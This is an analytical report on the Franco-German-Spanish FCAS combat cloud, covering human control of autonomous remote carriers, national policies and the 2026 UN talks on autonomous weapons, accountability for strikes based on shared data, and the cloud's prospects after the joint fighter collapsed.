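The military case for letting drones act alone rests on speed and jamming. Koch (2024) writes in *Information Fusion for Defence* that forces have to observe, decide and act "at machine speed". By Koch and Grohs's figures, an SA-22 can launch a missile four to six seconds after detecting a drone, so the drone may have no time to ask a person what to do. If a remote carrier can do nothing useful without permission, an enemy can also disable it by jamming the link.

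This argument is more convincing for evasive manoeuvres than for strikes. A carrier can dodge a missile, jam a radar or fly home without choosing anyone to kill. It could also finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen. Some drones in Ukraine already do this. The operator selects the target, and image-tracking software steers the drone over the final stretch if the signal fails. Searching for a new target after losing the link is much harder to reconcile with human control.

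Even an earlier approval becomes outdated. Suppose a pilot approves a strike on a truck that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, and the link then fails. After one minute the truck could be up to about 800 metres from its last position. After ten minutes it could be more than 8 kilometres away, and the search area would cover over 200 square kilometres. A carrier that attacked the most similar truck in that area would in effect be choosing its own target.

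The builders had not settled these questions. Azzano and colleagues list weapon release, the loss of a data link, the recovery of armed carriers and unplanned targets among the matters still to be defined. Rieks accepts that electronic warfare can break links and gives this as a reason to keep a pilot in the formation.

Koch offers a different answer, based on a frigate's defences against low-flying missiles. The threat appears so late that the system runs fully automatically, but the commander decides when to switch it on, and people set its parameters beforehand. Limits on the area, time and types of target could give people similar control over a remote carrier, and Thales's autonomy contract appears to be a similar idea. The Red Cross committee also recommended such limits in 2021, along with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. So the two sides partly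 agree on the safeguards, though the committee would still call such a carrier an autonomous weapon. However, there are usually fewer civilians near the targets of a frigate at sea than near those of a drone over a road.

SATNUS did not report testing weapon decisions in its drone flights. A useful trial would cut the links at unexpected moments after the attack was approved, move the target or put a similar civilian vehicle in its place, and record whether each carrier continued, waited or turned back. It would also need to show that a person could cancel the attack once the links returned.

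### National policies and the UN conference

France, Germany and Spain all say people must control force, but they describe the limit differently. In their 2018 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties opposed "autonomous weapon systems that defy human control" and sought a worldwide ban, although Azzano and colleagues note that the government had not formally supported one at the United Nations.

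France uses a narrower definition. In a speech published by sdquebec.ca, the French armed forces minister described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that could operate without any human supervision and alter their own missions. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, written for the ministry, also does not count decision-support systems as lethal weapon systems, even if they play a role in combat. By that definition, the cloud's target recommendations would not make it an autonomous weapon, however quickly people approved them.

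Spanish statements on human control are firm but general. At an international summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, the Defence Staff's AI centre said that AI must always be subject to human control (Spanish Defence Staff, *The Defence Staff's Artificial Intelligence Reference Centre has participated in the Third*, 2026). Lieutenant General José María Millán, who runs the defence ministry's information systems centre, said that AI does not replace human judgement but amplifies its consequences (Revista Española de Defensa, 2026). Neither statement sets a minimum time for a decision or a rule for when links are lost.

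In 2022 the three countries and four other European states proposed a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control, and rules for other autonomous weapons. The European Defence Fund does not pay for systems that lack meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of individuals, according to the law firm CMS. But the three governments pay for NGWS themselves, so this condition would not automatically apply to the cloud.

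A binding global rule on autonomous weapons is not close. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The convention works by consensus, which gives every state a veto. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Expert talks will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

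*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a policy paper from the European think tank cep, argues that if Europe adopted limits alone, without commitments that others can verify, the limits would impose uneven burdens and bring few of the humanitarian benefits that might justify them. This is a reasonable objection to giving up a whole class of weapons, but a weaker objection to testing whether crews notice errors, because a force that attacks the wrong targets also wastes its weapons.

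### Who answers for a strike based on shared data

Suppose a Spanish remote carrier reports a radar, software run by Germany combines the report with other data, and a French pilot fires at what turns out to be a civilian truck. The error could have started in the carrier's sensor, in the software that matched the reports or in the pilot's reading of the display. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds all three countries, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, so the French pilot and commanders cannot hand this duty to Spain or Germany. But how much they can verify depends on what the network shows them, and the pilot has little to check if Spain shares a position but keeps the image secret.

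Rieks points out that an operator could face blame either for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Koch says responsibility always lies with the people who use, build and design the machine, never with the machine itself. In a shared cloud, those people would work for several companies and three armed forces. The working group's 2023 minutes record only that failures could occur anywhere in the chain of command and that investigations would follow. Rieks suggests borrowing from civil aviation, which combines very reliable parts with insurance for the remaining risk, but concedes that this becomes difficult with several connected systems. Insurance could compensate a victim's family, but it would not help a court or a commander determine who had made the mistake.

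The working group was also poorly suited to settling a dispute between three countries. It planned to bring in Spanish and French participants in October 2021, according to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting*, but the essay on human control later called it a "purely German affair".

Each target would need a record of which sensors supplied data on it, which software version combined that data, who changed the target's identification and what uncertainty the pilot saw. The partners could test such records by inserting a false report from one country's sensor into a joint exercise and asking investigators from the other two to trace it. If they could not find the source, a pilot in a real operation would probably take the blame for an error that began elsewhere.

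## Whether the shared cloud can outlive the joint fighter

The joint fighter ended because of a dispute over who would control its development. The cloud had little to do with that dispute, but the three countries had tied the cloud's contracts, timetable and demonstrations to the aircraft.

### How the joint fighter ended

Dassault led the fighter pillar, and Airbus held the German and Spanish shares. According to SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026), Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor but wanted "interdependency", while Dassault wanted Airbus as a subcontractor. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, favoured a "best athlete" model, in which Dassault would choose suppliers and divide the work as it saw fit. Dassault reportedly demanded 80 per cent of the work in spring 2025, but it denies doing so.

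Archambault puts most of the blame on the governments. In September 2025, eight years into the programme, Trappier told a parliamentary commission that the partners had still not agreed on the size of the aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany needed neither and planned to fly American F-35s alongside the new jet.

In a speech published by the German government (2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that he and President Macron had tried for months to bring the companies together, and that a mediation followed. At a summit in Tivat, Montenegro, on 5 June 2026, the two leaders decided to give up the joint fighter, and they announced the decision on 8 June. Großwald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years*, a defence newsletter article, reports that Merz had refused to fund a jet on which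 German industry would work under Dassault. Dassault will now develop a French fighter alone.

In Germany, Airbus formed an alliance called Team Gen 6 to build a successor to the joint fighter. Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* lists the other members as MBDA, Hensoldt, Diehl Defence, MTU Aero Engines, Liebherr, Autoflug and Rohde & Schwarz. Hensoldt, Diehl and Rohde & Schwarz had also worked under Indra in the sensors pillar, through the FCMS consortium. Defence minister Boris Pistorius spoke of three main options for the period after 2040 (Jennings (2026), *ILA 2026*). He also said that Berlin had not yet decided whether to commit to a new jet (dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026)), so Team Gen 6 was still an industry proposal without a government order.

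### What each side hoped to keep

At the Berlin air show on 10 June, Merz said he hoped to save the combat cloud, which he called "the real core of FCAS", according to The Irish Times' *Germany plots next steps after European fighter jet project collapses* (2026). He wanted to make it a central Franco-German project. The French and German defence ministers were to outline the new arrangement by July, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026). Großwald reported at the time that Airbus, Thales and Indra would continue the work.

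The next day, six companies in Spain signed a statement offering their capacities to the country "and its possible partners" for a new-generation combat system. Economía Digital's *Las empresas españolas de defensa se alían para impulsar el futuro caza* (2026) lists them as Airbus, GMV, Oesía, Indra, ITP Aero and Sener. Airbus was also one of the two companies at the centre of the quarrel. The six warned that uncertainty put their knowledge, partners and supply chains at risk, according to Space War's *Spanish firms ready to build new fighter jet after failed project*. They were asking for much more than the survival of the cloud, since ITP Aero, for example, makes engines and needs an aircraft to put them in. Defence minister Margarita Robles said that industrial interests had prevailed over European security.

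Fernández (2026) reported on 11 June, in *Espanya continuarà creant un núvol de combat aeri*, that Spain also planned to keep creating a combat cloud and that its defence ministry had been in contact with Sweden. This could mean taking a share in a renewed joint project or building a national system on Indra's own product, Nimbus. The contacts with Sweden could offer another option, because Germany was also considering Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, as a partner.

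Archambault viewed the cloud pillar favourably but was much less hopeful about the joint work, and on 1 July he called talk of continuing parts of NGWS "illusory". He argued that all pillars had to enter each phase together, so the stalled fighter had kept the others out of Phase 2. As a result, their contracts had expired or were about to, and most work had stopped by June. Any continuation would need new objectives and perhaps new teams.

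This is a strong argument against continuing the old programme but a weaker one against starting another, because the governments made the rule and can drop it, and Archambault accepts that they need not discard the finished work. He also reports that Germany still wanted to develop the remaining pillars with both France and Spain.

### What France and Germany agreed in July

The ministers met their deadline with a single paragraph in the German government's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026), dated 17 July. In it, France and Germany promise to define a "European collaborative combat standard" so that all European fighters, combat drones and remote carriers can work together. They also promise a secure framework with an open, modular architecture and shared interfaces, and "the exploration of common technological solutions" for sharing information.

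The text does not mention FCAS, the combat cloud, Spain or Indra. It also contains no budget, deadline or list of companies for the standard. The two governments were more specific about their joint tank project, promising a research programme on collaborative combat that would lead to a proof of concept.

A standard is a much smaller undertaking than a cloud. It is a set of rules for how systems exchange data, while a cloud also needs radios, common software and applications that someone has to write and pay for. France and Germany could keep their promise of a standard and still buy separate clouds. The "common technological solutions" might lead to shared software, but the governments promised only to explore them.

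The German government's summary of that day's press conference, *Working together to build a secure Europe* (2026), gives a similar impression. It lists closer cooperation on air defence, stand-off weapons and the tank maker KNDS as the response to the fighter's failure, but does not mention the cloud, which Merz had wanted to make a central project five weeks earlier.

Spain's absence from the defence text does not necessarily mean it is excluded, since the meeting was bilateral and the standard is meant for all European air systems. But the two governments did name Spain when they planned other work with it. In the German government's *Conclusion of the 26. Franco-German Ministerial Council* (2026), from the same day, they agreed to hold talks with Spain and Portugal about a hydrogen pipeline.

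The defence conclusions also set up a regular dialogue between the German state secretary for armament and the head of the French procurement agency, who are well placed to turn the paragraph on the cloud into a project. A joint contract for shared software would show that the cloud had survived, but a published standard alone would show only that the two countries wanted to connect their separate systems.

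### Germany's software from Helsing

On 29 June, before the July meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract with Helsing, the Munich defence AI company. The report drew on documents seen by Politico. Helsing's software would link fighters, drones, satellites and sensors in a project called the Combat Fighter System Nucleus (CFSN). Stan describes CFSN as a national version of the cloud that Germany was building instead of waiting for a new multinational effort.

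The German parliament's budget committee approved just over €220 million for CFSN in July, according to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026). That sum covers Helsing's software, two experimental combat drones called BALU, two ground control stations and other items. The reported €580 million, more than two and a half times as much, may include later stages that the committee has not yet approved, or the ministry may have reduced the plan.

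By 4 November, Helsing had delivered part of the work, the source code of its Mission Operating System Bundeswehr (MissionOSBw), to the German procurement office. The account comes from the office's press centre, which calls the code a central result of the project. The delivery implies a working agreement between Helsing and the office, although CPM Defence Network does not give a signing date or the value of Helsing's share. Tests with the experimental aircraft are still to come.

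The procurement office calls MissionOSBw "Government Open Source Software", which means that the German state holds the code and can change it without Helsing, not that anyone can download it. Companies can develop radar, sensor-processing or autonomy modules separately and plug them in through open interfaces.

Germany was preparing CFSN as a national alternative before the joint fighter collapsed, while the joint cloud was still under contract. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says Germany revealed CFSN in November 2025 and understood it as a way to keep German industry organised if FCAS failed. Defense Archives' *Germany moves to reframe FCAS with National Plans* reports that officials in Berlin were already describing CFSN as the "structural successor" to FCAS, meant to deliver Europe's first working combat cloud.

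CFSN could replace some parts of the joint cloud and complement others. MissionOSBw does much the same job as the common operating system that the three companies had planned to share, with Airbus leading the work. A German drone would hardly need both, so Helsing's software will probably replace the common system in Germany, at least on drones. It could still complement the July agreement by exchanging data with French and Spanish systems through the planned European standard.

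In *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air System*, Zerbin and Nolte (2026), two members of parliament for the far-right Alternative for Germany, asked the government whether CFSN would become part of FCAS or replace it, how many stages it would have, and which parts of FCAS would continue with which countries. They also asked who may use the data, software and licences that the programme has produced. If each country may use all the results of Phase 1B, any of them can continue alone, but if each company keeps its own results, a country that wants the whole design needs the other two.

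Whether the shared cloud can outlive the joint fighter also depends partly on whether the German procurement office gives France and Spain the descriptions of MissionOSBw's interfaces. With these, French and Spanish companies can write modules for MissionOSBw or connect their own systems to it. If the office shares them only with German companies, CFSN will remain a national cloud, however modular its design.

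### Specifying a network without a common aircraft

Archambault's technical objection is harder to answer than his point about contracts. He writes that early work on the cloud, the engine and the sensors needed only general information about the fighter, but building demonstrators required much closer integration with it. If he is right, Airbus, Thales and Indra cooperated well partly because they had not yet reached the difficult stage.

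The counterargument is that a network always has to serve many kinds of aircraft. Link 16 already does, as Airbus's 2021 drone trial with Eurofighters and Tornados showed. The planned cloud would also connect ships, satellites and ground forces, which don't share a design with any fighter.

Both arguments can be correct, because they apply to different amounts of data. An aircraft sharing the positions of 1,000 objects once a second, in reports of 100 bytes each, would need 0.8 megabits per second, excluding link overhead. An uncompressed high-definition video stream needs about 1,500 megabits per second, nearly 1,900 times as much. Compression would shrink it greatly but lose some detail that sensor fusion might need.

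Engineers can write rules for sharing position reports without knowing much about the aircraft. To write rules for sharing raw sensor data, they need to know where the antennas sit, how much power and cooling the computers receive, and how much the aircraft can transmit before an enemy detects it. France and Germany can therefore specify a useful network now, but probably not the most ambitious version of what they had planned.

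The Rafale and Eurofighter are the obvious aircraft for a test. The two air forces could fly both with prototype equipment, have them build a common picture through the new standard, and measure delays and position errors while someone jams the links. Success would show that the work can proceed without a new fighter. If the engineers could not finish the specification until they had chosen a future aircraft, Archambault's objection would hold.

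### Two fighters and one cloud

If France and Germany build separate fighters, a common standard becomes more useful. A force might include a new French fighter, a new German one, Rafales, Eurofighters and two types of drone. Engineers would need 15 translations if they wrote a separate one for each pair of types, but only six with a common standard, one for each type.

Separate fighters also remove one cause of conflict, because Dassault and Airbus no longer have to agree on who leads the aircraft. Each can keep its design secret and share only an agreed interface. Großwald reports a similar argument from MTU, which wants a single engine consortium to supply both national jets.

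Unlike the engine partners, the cloud partners did not form a joint venture. Their separate work packages make it easier for each company to turn its part into a national product, and all three already promote their own cloud products.

Testing would also become harder. If each of the six aircraft types had two software versions in service, there would be 60 pairings of different types to check. Testing each version against the standard would reduce the work, but someone would still need the authority to reject versions that did not comply. In the old programme, the companies could not even agree on Item Zero, their common plan. National timetables may also diverge, and if France built its fighter first, Germany could have to accept choices France had already made.

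On balance, separate fighters strengthen the case for a common standard but weaken the case for common software. How much remains in common will depend on the fighter contracts. Dassault was never a main partner in the cloud pillar, and according to Archambault, Trappier saw few incentives to share benefits with Airbus, particularly from exports. France would probably have to require the standard in its contract with Dassault, and Germany in its contract with whoever builds its jet. If they add it only after the designs are fixed, they will have to pay for expensive changes or settle for a simpler link.

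### Room for Indra

Indra's clearest argument for a place is Spain's money. Each country paid a third of NGWS. If Spain left and the cost stayed the same, France and Germany would each pay half, or 50 per cent more than before. For a contract the size of Phase 1B, each of their shares would rise from about €1.07 billion to €1.6 billion. This argument weakens as the project shrinks, because writing a standard costs far less than developing a cloud. Germany has also already shown with CFSN that it will pay for software by itself.

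An open standard would let Indra build compatible equipment even if Spain had no part in writing it. Indra would keep its access to the market but could lose its influence on the design and its guaranteed third of the work. Spain was in a similar position when Airbus and Thales began work on the cloud without Indra. Archambault lists sidelining Spain among the political failures of FCAS, and adds that the Spanish government was "more than happy to oblige".

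Investors did not treat the end of the fighter as a disaster for Indra. Its shares fell by more than 5 per cent at one point on 9 June, but were down only 0.1 per cent when Bolsamania published *Indra cae tras fracasar el proyecto del caza europeo* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence about the cloud's prospects, especially as investors had known about the quarrel for months, but it is consistent with the modest share of revenue that Indra expected from Phase 1B.

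Indra may also have Spanish funding that does not depend on a new agreement with Paris and Berlin. Theoderich, a contributor to an Austrian military forum, wrote in *DE/FR/ESP* that the Spanish defence ministry had awarded Indra an FCAS contract worth €540 million and a consortium another worth €160 million, both running from 22 December 2025. A forum post is weak evidence for such large sums. If the post is correct, Indra's contract alone is worth nearly as much as the €600 million it expected from all of Phase 1B, and could keep its engineers at work while the governments negotiate.

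The existing FCAS contracts end in 2026, so the Spanish government has little time to secure a successor. Indra would keep its position if the three countries signed a new contract giving it a defined part of the cloud. Even without a joint contract, a Spanish seat in the group that writes the standard would preserve some of Indra's influence. With national funding alone, Indra could continue to develop Nimbus but would have to adapt it to rules written by France and Germany.
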